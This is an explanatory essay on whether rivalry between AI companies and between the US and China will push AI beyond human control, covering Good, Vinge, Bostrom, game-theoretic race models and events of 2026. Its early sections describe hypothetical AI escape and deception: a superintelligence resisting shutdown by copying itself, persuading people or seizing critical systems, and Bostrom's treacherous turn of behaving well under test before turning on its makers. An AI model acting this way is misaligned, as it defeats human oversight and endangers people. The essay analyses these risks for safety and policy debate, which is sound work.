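# The argument that competition drives AI beyond human control

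## The claim and its premises

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are building AI systems that grow more capable every year. Many researchers, officials and company heads argue that rivalry between these companies, and between the two countries, will lead to AI that people cannot control. According to the argument, each rival fears that another will get ahead, so none slows down alone, and each takes less care over safety than it would without competitors. The systems would eventually exceed people at almost all mental work, and people would then be unable to correct them or switch them off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), a recent statement of the argument, counts loss of control as one of three dangers of a race between the United States and China, and the only new one. The other two, that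 the rival wins or that the race sets off a war, are familiar from earlier arms races.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Some definitions require less. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0 to 100 percent on the kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give to people. This difference matters because the argument depends on AI doing the work of AI researchers, which a well-educated adult usually cannot do. It may also explain part of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. According to Rendall and colleagues, many people now expect it within a decade, while a few maintain that it has already arrived.

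Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, a definition that follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably correct, stop or replace AI systems whose actions matter to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people in this state have no clear path to regaining control. It covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, prefer to define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that view, people who can no longer secure their food supply have lost control even if no machine has gained any. This broader definition is a useful check on the argument, because losing command of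 an AI system is different from losing the things people care about, and writers often imply that the first leads to the second without showing how. Chin and colleagues also point out that control always belongs to someone, so one group may keep it in a situation where another has lost it.

A race is competition in which each side speeds up because it fears the others will get a capability first. Plenty of competition is not a race in this sense. For example, a company may compete for customers but still release its next model on the date it would have chosen without any rivals.

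### Surpassing people and escaping them

Writers on the subject often treat three claims as one, though each can be true without the others: that AI will surpass people, that people will lose control of it, and that competition is the cause.

A machine can surpass people in intelligence and still be under their control. A chess program running on an ordinary laptop will beat the world champion, but anyone in the room can close the lid. The program considers only chess positions and can act only by choosing a move, so it cannot resist being shut down, and nobody's wages or water supply depend on it. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 passage in which Alan Turing supposed that machines might come to think more intelligently than people, and that people might still keep them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Turing wrote that even then we should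 "feel greatly humbled".

Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy to think that people could simply pull the plug on a superintelligence. Their reasons depend on two things the chess program lacks: an aim in the world outside the game and the means to resist shutdown. Shutdown would thwart almost any such aim, so a system that pursued one would have a reason to prevent it. To do so, a superintelligence could spread copies of itself over the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. If Rendall and colleagues are right, ability alone is not enough for escape, but general ability combined with such aims might be. That chess programs have long stayed under human control is therefore weak evidence that a superintelligence would too.

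Chin and colleagues argue that people can also lose varying degrees of control to AI far below superintelligence, simply because it disrupts things they rely on. They argue that loss of control in this wide sense has long been possible.

The claim about competition is also separate, because a developer with no rivals could still misjudge its own system and lose control of it. To show that competition is the cause, one has to show that loss of control would be less likely, or would come later, without rivals.

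### From Good to Bostrom

The idea that AI would improve itself came before the argument about competition and did not involve rivalry. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the machines would determine whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

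The statistician I. J. Good put the reasoning into its best-known form six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the passage leaves the repetition implicit: one system designs a second, the second designs a third, and each should be better at designing than the last. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems contribute to the design of more capable successors, which then contribute more.

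Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. The whole problem of control is how to meet that condition. The paper's abstract nonetheless opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the reasoning does not depend on a date.

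In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge added competition to the argument. He claimed that if superhuman intelligence is possible, people cannot avoid creating it. Progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, he argued, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This assumes that any ban would fail to stop someone who is able and willing to break it.

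Vinge then considered a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler to keep superhuman machines safe by physical confinement or by built-in rules. He argued that confinement would fail by comparing the machine to a person locked in a house who can communicate only with masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and over some years the prisoner would surely find "helpful advice" for them that happened to set the prisoner free. Vinge's objection to rules is more relevant here. He argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than machines without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous kind. On this account, competition both defeats bans and selects against caution.

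Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined competition to build AI and the difficulty of controlling it in one detailed argument. Brundage's *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* summarises the part about control, which begins with the possibility that AI rises quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. One project might then get so far ahead that it could achieve its goals, whatever they were, on a global scale. Two theses explain why this is dangerous. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not have goals that people would recognise as good. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. A superintelligence with badly chosen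 goals would therefore tend to resist correction and compete with people for what they need.

The part about racing comes near the end of the book. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's guide to it, says that if several projects are close to success and the first to succeed will gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning.

A passage that appears separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* connects the two parts of the argument. Bostrom imagines years in which automation gets safer as it gets smarter, and people who warn of disaster are repeatedly wrong. Governments regard the industry as key to economic competitiveness and military security. A group of researchers tests a promising general system in an isolated environment, and it behaves well. Too much has been invested in the project for anyone to pull back, so they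 release the system. But a system that expects to become strong later has reason to cooperate while it is weak, and once it is strong enough it turns on its makers. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. The story proves nothing about real systems, but it illustrates a specific danger, which is that the pressure to proceed leads people to accept good test results as sufficient when those results have stopped being informative.

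### The five premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Several rivals each expect a large gain from being first to build the most capable AI, or a large loss from being second.
2. So none of them stops alone, and an agreement to stop together is hard to reach.
3. Rivalry makes each of them less careful.
4. AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, because AI can do AI research.
5. Superintelligence built under these conditions would not stay under human control.

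The conclusion is that competition drives AI beyond human control.

For people to lose control in this way, developers must keep going (premise 2), their work must produce superintelligence (premise 4), and the superintelligence must escape (premise 5). The large stakes in premise 1 are meant to explain why nobody stops, but there could be other reasons. Bostrom's imagined researchers, for instance, are unwilling to throw away most of a century's work. If that were the only reason, people might still lose control, but competition would not be the cause.

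The importance of premise 3 depends on why one believes that superintelligence would escape. If no amount of care could keep it under control, cutting corners makes no difference to the result. Competition then does harm only by keeping developers from stopping, and only a halt would prevent the escape. If control is possible but takes years of expensive work, the argument depends on premise 3, because rivals who were as careful as a lone developer might end the race with a superintelligence that people controlled. In that case, extra time and money for safety research could be enough. People who agree on the conclusion can therefore disagree sharply about the remedy.

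The word "quickly" in premise 4 also matters. If a race took several decades to reach superintelligence, developers would have many intermediate systems to learn from. According to Ord, in a rapid rise, capabilities would probably outpace both safety research and society's ability to respond, and bigger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful ones. A rapid rise would also widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. This strengthens premise 1, because the faster rivals expect AI to improve itself, the more they expect to gain by being first. Even if that expectation is wrong, two countries could race each other toward an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in capability through recursive self-improvement, that never happens.

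Rejecting premise 4 does not fully answer the worry, because a second version of the argument replaces premises 4 and 5. In this version, companies, armies and governments hand decisions to AI one at a time because those that do outcompete those that don't, and eventually people can no longer take the decisions back. This requires neither superintelligence nor a sudden leap. Chin and colleagues cite Kulveit and others, who in 2025 described such an outcome as one in which people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The first version corresponds roughly to the route in the Singapore document in which AI undermines human control, and the second to the route in which people cede it.

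### Who accepts what

Vinge held that superhuman AI was inevitable if it was possible, and expected it between 2005 and 2030. Bostrom defends the argument as describing a serious possibility among a wide range of outcomes. Rendall and colleagues defend it as a warning and reject the idea that the race is inevitable. They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could still avoid provoking it. Some American officials accept premise 1 but favour racing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

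The political scientist James Fearon questions the size of the prize in premise 1, arguing that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Miles Brundage questions premise 3 in comments reproduced in *Superintelligence 28*. He says that customers may reward careful companies, and that AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful.

Premise 4 has drawn the most varied objections, and Brundage collects several early ones. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a single project could race ahead of the rest of the world, because he sees intelligence as a name for many separate skills, with no single way to improve them all. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding makes a technology progress much faster. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, suggested in 2015 that growing complexity might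 keep machines from advancing far beyond human ability. He has since become one of the most prominent people to warn of catastrophic risk from AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, consider a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030.

People reject premise 5 for different reasons. Drexler thought that confinement and rules could make the results of superhuman machines safe to use. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that such machines would have no drive to preserve themselves unless someone built it in. Rendall and colleagues report that others have suggested a superintelligence might pursue the values people would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. This would require intelligence to lead to moral insight, which philosophers dispute, and the machine to act on that insight.

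## Why a rival might refuse to stop alone

Two governments could both believe that superintelligence might escape human control, both prefer that nobody build it yet, and still build it. Each has to consider what would happen if it stopped and the other did not. According to premises 1 and 2, that outcome is bad enough to keep both going. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows which assumptions this claim needs.

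### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Both sides racing is the only stable outcome, meaning the only one in which neither could do better by changing its own choice alone. Neither side can rely on the other's promise to stop, since each would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its word. To change the outcome, someone has to change the payoffs, for example by punishing whoever races.

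In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Both holding back is stable, and so is both racing. Each side needs some way to be sure the other will hold back. Once both are sure, neither wants to break an agreement to hold back, so nobody needs to enforce it.

People who call the race unavoidable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In a trust dilemma, too, neither side will stop alone if it expects the other to continue, so this half of premise 2 still holds. But how hard it is to reach an agreement then depends on inspection and trust, which rivals have sometimes achieved, as in nuclear arms control.

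### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Two equally capable countries each choose to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 0. If both pause, each gets 0.5, the value of an even chance of winning safely later. A catastrophe is worth −C to each country, so C = 3 means a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good. The risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if one country races and 25 percent if both do, and a country that races alone always finishes first.

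A country that races while its rival pauses has an 85 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 15 percent chance of losing C, for an average of 0.85 − 0.15C. If both race, each has a 37.5 percent chance of winning safely (half of 75 percent) and a 25 percent chance of losing C, for an average of 0.375 − 0.25C. A country that pauses while its rival races gains nothing and still has a 15 percent chance of losing C, for an average of −0.15C.

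| What a country gets on average | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Both race | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.875 |
| It pauses, the rival races | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.75 |

If the rival pauses, racing is better than pausing when 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, which means C is below 2.33. If the rival races, racing is better when 0.375 − 0.25C is more than −0.15C, which means C is below 3.75. So when C is below 2.33, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When C is between 2.33 and 3.75, each country does best by copying the other, which is a trust dilemma. When C is above 3.75, pausing is better whatever the rival does. The same two countries with the same technology can be in any of these situations, depending on how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

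In the middle range, a country has to guess what its rival will do. At C = 3, it should pause if it thinks the chance that the rival will pause is above 43 percent. That threshold is 83 percent at C = 2.5 and about 13 percent at C = 3.5. The more both sides fear a catastrophe, the less confident each needs to be that the other will pause.

These results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a second racer adds risk. If one racer were as dangerous as two, pausing while a rival raced would protect nobody, and each country would always answer racing with racing, however large C was. The second is the value of a mutual pause, which affects the lower threshold. A government that wanted only to avoid domination by its rival might value such a pause at nearly 1. It would then have no reason to race against a paused rival at any C, since racing alone is worth at most 0.85. The prisoner's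 dilemma therefore arises only if governments want much more than safety from each other.

### How the prize, the risk and the gap change the game

A fuller version of this game comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Some of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead, starting from zero.
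- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is relative to a safe win worth 1, as in the example above.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, stands for doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas it works as noise, so that extra speed has less effect on who wins.

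Roussel and colleagues assume that a winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time and that a winner that paused never does. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, including one of over 2,700 people in which at least 38 percent put the chance of outcomes on this scale at 10 percent or higher. None of these surveys compared racing with pausing, so the figure is a plausible guess. Assuming no risk after a pause favors the case for pausing, because it means that slow development always ends well.

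Four outcomes are possible. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, because each fears a catastrophe more than it wants to win. In "Preemption" both race, and no other outcome is stable. "Trust" is the trust dilemma. In "Subversion" the leader pauses, since it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds:

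| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Racing always better below | Pausing always better above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |

The trust dilemma lies between the two thresholds. It covers a very wide range when the prize is large and there is little uncertainty, because a second racer adds little danger in this model. The risk is about 12 percent with one racer and 15 percent with two, so a state that expects its rival to race has little to lose by joining in. A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes a pause easier to sustain.

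States have more reason to race when they are nearly equal, because a small burst of speed can decide the result. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state that races against an equally capable, paused rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. A leader that would win 88 percent of the time anyway can raise its chance only to 97 percent, so it has much less reason to race. Between equals, mutual racing is stable until C reaches 8.9. With the 88 percent leader, it is stable only until C reaches about 1.4, because the leader then prefers to pause. The laggard keeps racing alone until C reaches about 3.6.

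*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reduces the question to one inequality. Let A be the payoff of the first country to reach AGI, B the payoff of the second, x a cautious country's chance of beating an accelerating one, and c the loss both suffer if either accelerates. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and in a trust dilemma if it is smaller. For example, if caution cuts a country's chance of being first from 50 to 30 percent, the prisoner's dilemma holds as long as c is less than a fifth of the difference between A and B. In this model, one accelerating country creates the whole danger, so pausing is never better against a rival that accelerates.

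Abraham and colleagues also model countries that choose repeatedly between restraint and acceleration until AGI arrives. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, the ordinary returns from steady progress matter more than the prize, and restraint can last if they exceed those from accelerating. If the prize outweighs the risk, restraint becomes harder as AGI starts to look imminent. An agreement might therefore be easiest to make early, when countries see less need for one. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that conditions for cooperation can appear once a model includes cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment.

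*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, uses a similar model in which nothing happens if neither side builds. If winning is worth W and a catastrophe is a loss of D, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma once the probability of catastrophe is above W/(W + D). This threshold is 50 percent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

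The harm from losing the race does not appear in this formula, so fear of losing cannot turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the more a country fears losing, the more it has to trust its rival before it pauses. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should pause when it is at least 44 percent confident that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be at least 71 percent confident.

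### The case for racing

The best-known case for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists, each smarter than the best human scientists, that could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. To show how much a technological lead matters, he cites the 1991 Gulf War. A coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the Iraqi army, then the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000.

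On this view, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and in a rapid intelligence explosion a few months might be enough. Nuclear weapons would not protect the loser. Better sensors could find its submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. The winner could then make its position permanent, because a dictator with a perfectly obedient robotic army and police force would not have to fear coups and uprisings as past dictators did. If the loser can never recover, stopping first is far more dangerous than an ordinary foreign policy mistake, which a later government can correct.

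Aschenbrenner objects to treaties because a country could gain so much by breaking one. Soviet and American arms control in the 1980s left both sides with thousands of warheads, so secretly building some more would have gained either country little. Under a ban on superintelligence, a secret programme could give a country a decisive advantage. He also argues that any government that took the safety risks seriously would understand how much it could gain from superintelligence. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that a country can build nuclear weapons and never fire them, whereas building superintelligence and using it are the same act. Once a rival's aligned superintelligence is running, a country has no way to retaliate.

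Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence could escape control, and thinks developers might need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to prevent this. Only a country with a comfortable lead could stop for that long without being overtaken. If the United States had a two-year lead, it could use part of that time for safety work and then offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. This fits Roussel and colleagues' finding that a clear leader has more reason to pause than either of two evenly matched rivals.

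The case for racing also depends on how large the lead is. Aschenbrenner himself says that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety and that both countries would then rush through their own intelligence explosions. He also thinks China could match the United States by building power plants faster and by stealing American algorithms or finished models. If it did, racing would produce the close contest he most wants to avoid.

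### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main assumptions of the case for racing and argue that, if true, they make racing unwise. The assumptions are that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. A rival that saw such a weapon coming would then have strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. To avoid an attack, a country would have to keep an enormous project secret, race a rival that did not understand the stakes, or let the rival stay close enough to hope for victory. But there is no urgent reason to race a rival that does not understand the stakes, and a lead over a close rival is not safe.

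The same assumptions raise the risk of losing control. A system that could defeat every army on Earth would endanger its owner if it stopped obeying. To get that far ahead of rival systems, it would also have to improve very fast, leaving little time to learn how to control it. Even an obedient system would give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, and that inspection "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". They expect a superintelligence project to be fairly easy to tell apart from civilian AI because it would need very large data centres, but concede that more efficient or widely distributed training could change this.

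Katzke and Futerman also give an example that weakens their argument. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling superintelligence if it builds it. If it does not build it, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will, and it considers domination by China as bad as human extinction. Building then carries a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome and waiting carries a 20 percent chance, so a government that cares only about avoiding that outcome builds. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state would still hold back if it believed that its rival would. That is right, but it would need to be fairly confident. In the worked example, a government that saw no difference between losing and catastrophe (C = 0) and valued a mutual pause as highly as victory (both worth 1) would need to be about 71 percent confident that its rival was pausing. Katzke and Futerman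 are probably right that inspection need not be perfect, but it would have to be quite good between governments that fear domination this much.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Each generation of AI may be only somewhat better than the last, so a country would need to be many generations ahead to dominate another. A rival can keep the gap small by stealing the leader's models. Observers put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level scale of security, where the top level would stop the best-resourced state hackers. A rival that could not catch up by theft might sabotage the leader or bomb its data centres. A rapid intelligence explosion could open a wide gap, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the resulting system, in which case the leading country would gain no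 advantage from it.

They trace the effect on the game through a series of payoff tables, starting with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2, and restraint against a racer 0. The dangers of a race lower mutual racing to 1. Doubts about the decisive advantage lower racing alone to 3, at which point racing is no longer always the better choice. The benefits of cooperation then raise mutual restraint to 5, which makes the game a trust dilemma. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and a reader who thinks a lead would be decisive can still rank racing alone highest.

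The doubt about the prize is still a serious problem for premise 1, especially alongside Katzke and Futerman's argument. If superintelligence is powerful enough to make losing the race intolerable, losing control of it is intolerable too, and a rival may go to war to stop it. If it is less powerful, a country can survive coming second. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States become better able to withstand whatever an AI-equipped rival does, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this would reduce the winner's advantage, which makes a pause easier to sustain.

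Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that racing can create the threat it is meant to counter, because a country that sees its rival racing is more likely to start. They do not say what a government should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. Aschenbrenner's case is strongest in that situation, so a lot depends on how fixed the rival's intentions are.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

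Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose preventing a race through the threat of attack. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and go as far as missile strikes on data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that capable nations would probably make such threats anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn that impulse into orderly deterrence.

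The threat of sabotage changes the prisoner's dilemma by making racing less attractive even when the rival holds back. But it deters racing only if a failed attempt leaves the racer worse off than before. In the worked example with C = 1, racing alone is worth 0.70 and a mutual pause 0.5. If sabotage succeeded half the time and merely put both countries back where they started, racing would be worth 0.6, which is still better than pausing. To make pausing the better choice, a failed attempt would have to leave the racer more than 0.2 worse off than at the start, through wasted investment or the danger of war.

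Critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that states could carry out their threats of sabotage. A state has to know when to strike, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress toward superintelligence is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that there must be some level of progress that outsiders can both detect and interrupt early enough to prevent smarter-than-human systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips do not depend on any one large data centre. If developers eventually need less computing power to reach dangerous capabilities, sabotage would delay them but could not stop them for good.

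Deterrence could also lead to war. Well-protected projects might resist hackers and spies, which would leave missile strikes as the only credible threat, and a government might fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous system there. Deterrence also requires every government to know where the limit is and believe that the others will enforce it. Katzke and Futerman treat a rival's incentive to attack as one of the main reasons not to race. Both sides of this dispute expect a desperate rival to consider sabotage, but they disagree about whether the prospect of sabotage can be made stabilising. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot tell whether deterrence or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. They would keep deterrence as a possible way to buy time, but they have more confidence in cooperation.

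### What the models leave out

All these calculations treat the cost and probability of catastrophe as known and shared, but governments act on what they believe. Suppose that in the worked example one government puts C at 1 and the other at 3. The first races whatever the second does, so the second races too, and the risk rises to 25 percent. If the second government puts C at 5, it pauses, and the first builds superintelligence alone. Either way, one unworried government is enough to start the race. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing, and cite a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that it threatens humanity. That may be true, but we can't infer a president's estimate of C from the public's worry.

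False beliefs about the prize matter in the same way, since premise 1 concerns only what rivals expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about a small lead therefore weaken the premise only if governments come to share them. This also limits Katzke and Futerman's argument, which shows that believing in the prize while ignoring the danger would be inconsistent, because governments can still do both.

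Most of the models also have only two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this by arguing that few countries have the computing power and talent to compete, but they expect more players to make a pause harder to sustain, as in an earlier model where teams choose how much safety to give up. One reason may be that every rival has to pause. If each is 90 percent likely to pause and decides independently, the chance that all of them pause falls from 90 percent with one rival to 39 percent with nine. That is below the 43 percent that a country needed at C = 3 in the two-country example.

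Companies, rather than governments, do most of the building. A catastrophe would harm a company's owners and staff, but most of the damage would fall on people outside it, and a company can lose no more than everything it has. If the full harm is C = 5 and a company counts only a fifth of it, the company behaves as if C were 1. Companies can then be in a prisoner's dilemma at a level of risk where their governments would each be better off pausing. Individual leaders may also have personal reasons to continue. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* commented that, for someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing, building it soon could mean the difference between dying and living more or less forever. Roussel and colleagues note that elections can lead politicians to favour short-term decisions over their country's long-term interest.

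A government can stop a race among its own companies more easily than its race with other countries. If a law binds every developer in a country, none of them has to fear that a domestic competitor will carry on, and they don't need to trust each other. The fear of foreign competitors remains, and companies appeal to it when they oppose new rules. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI has argued that even some restrictions on the use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its race with China.

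## The present rivalry and the attempts to slow it

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies said publicly that AI was improving too fast and that they wanted to slow it down. By December two of the companies had temporarily held back part of their work, and none had stopped. The record is short, but it is a first real test of premises 1 and 2.

### Who is racing, and toward what

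The clearest race is between American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that month, wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Both companies continued the work even though senior people at each thought it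 was heading toward superintelligence too fast.

Both companies have financial motives as well as a fear of being overtaken. They were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, which Karpf considers the current leader, was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A company pursuing a market that large might build quickly even without rivals.

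The two governments' aims are harder to determine. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only make recommendations, wanted an American programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Still, American officials talk as if premise 1 were true. President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not. If China pulled ahead on AI, Bessent added, "then nothing else matters". It is less clear what they think the winner would gain. An American official who speaks of superintelligence may now mean only chatbots, because Trump ordered the federal government on 29 September to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, as Basu (2026)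 reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

American policy on chips has been inconsistent. Export controls limit China's access to the most advanced AI chips, which developers need in huge numbers to train a leading model. But the government has loosened the controls repeatedly, for example by letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently adopted a racing posture either, and it is hard to reconcile with Bessent's remark. In November 2026 the government tightened the controls. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026), a new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Such data centres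 had let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips abroad without importing them.

China is close behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. It was the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind.

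The real gap is probably wider. Raschka compared only models that the public can use, and OpenAI revealed in September that an unreleased model, more powerful than its best product, had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The gap also varies by task. Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Even so, the lead is far shorter than the two years that Aschenbrenner thought would let the United States stop for safety work, and close to the two months that he thought would leave no margin for it.

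### What China wants

Rendall and colleagues write that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues in *The most dangerous fiction* (2026) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these people probably believe it, but others may be exaggerating on purpose, since much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Rendall and colleagues compare them with interest groups in earlier rivalries that had privileged information about a foreign threat and gained from overstating it.

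Two other facts fit this view. AI Plus, the Chinese government's main recent plan for AI, published in August 2025, is mostly about spreading AI through industry, science and public services. Chinese developers have also published the weights of their strongest models, so anyone can copy them, including the American armed forces. The Chinese government would probably not allow this if it expected a few months' lead to decide the future of the world.

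The opposing evidence comes mainly from Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, told the company's cloud-computing conference that AGI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report on Chinese talk of superintelligence and the attention it was attracting in the United States.

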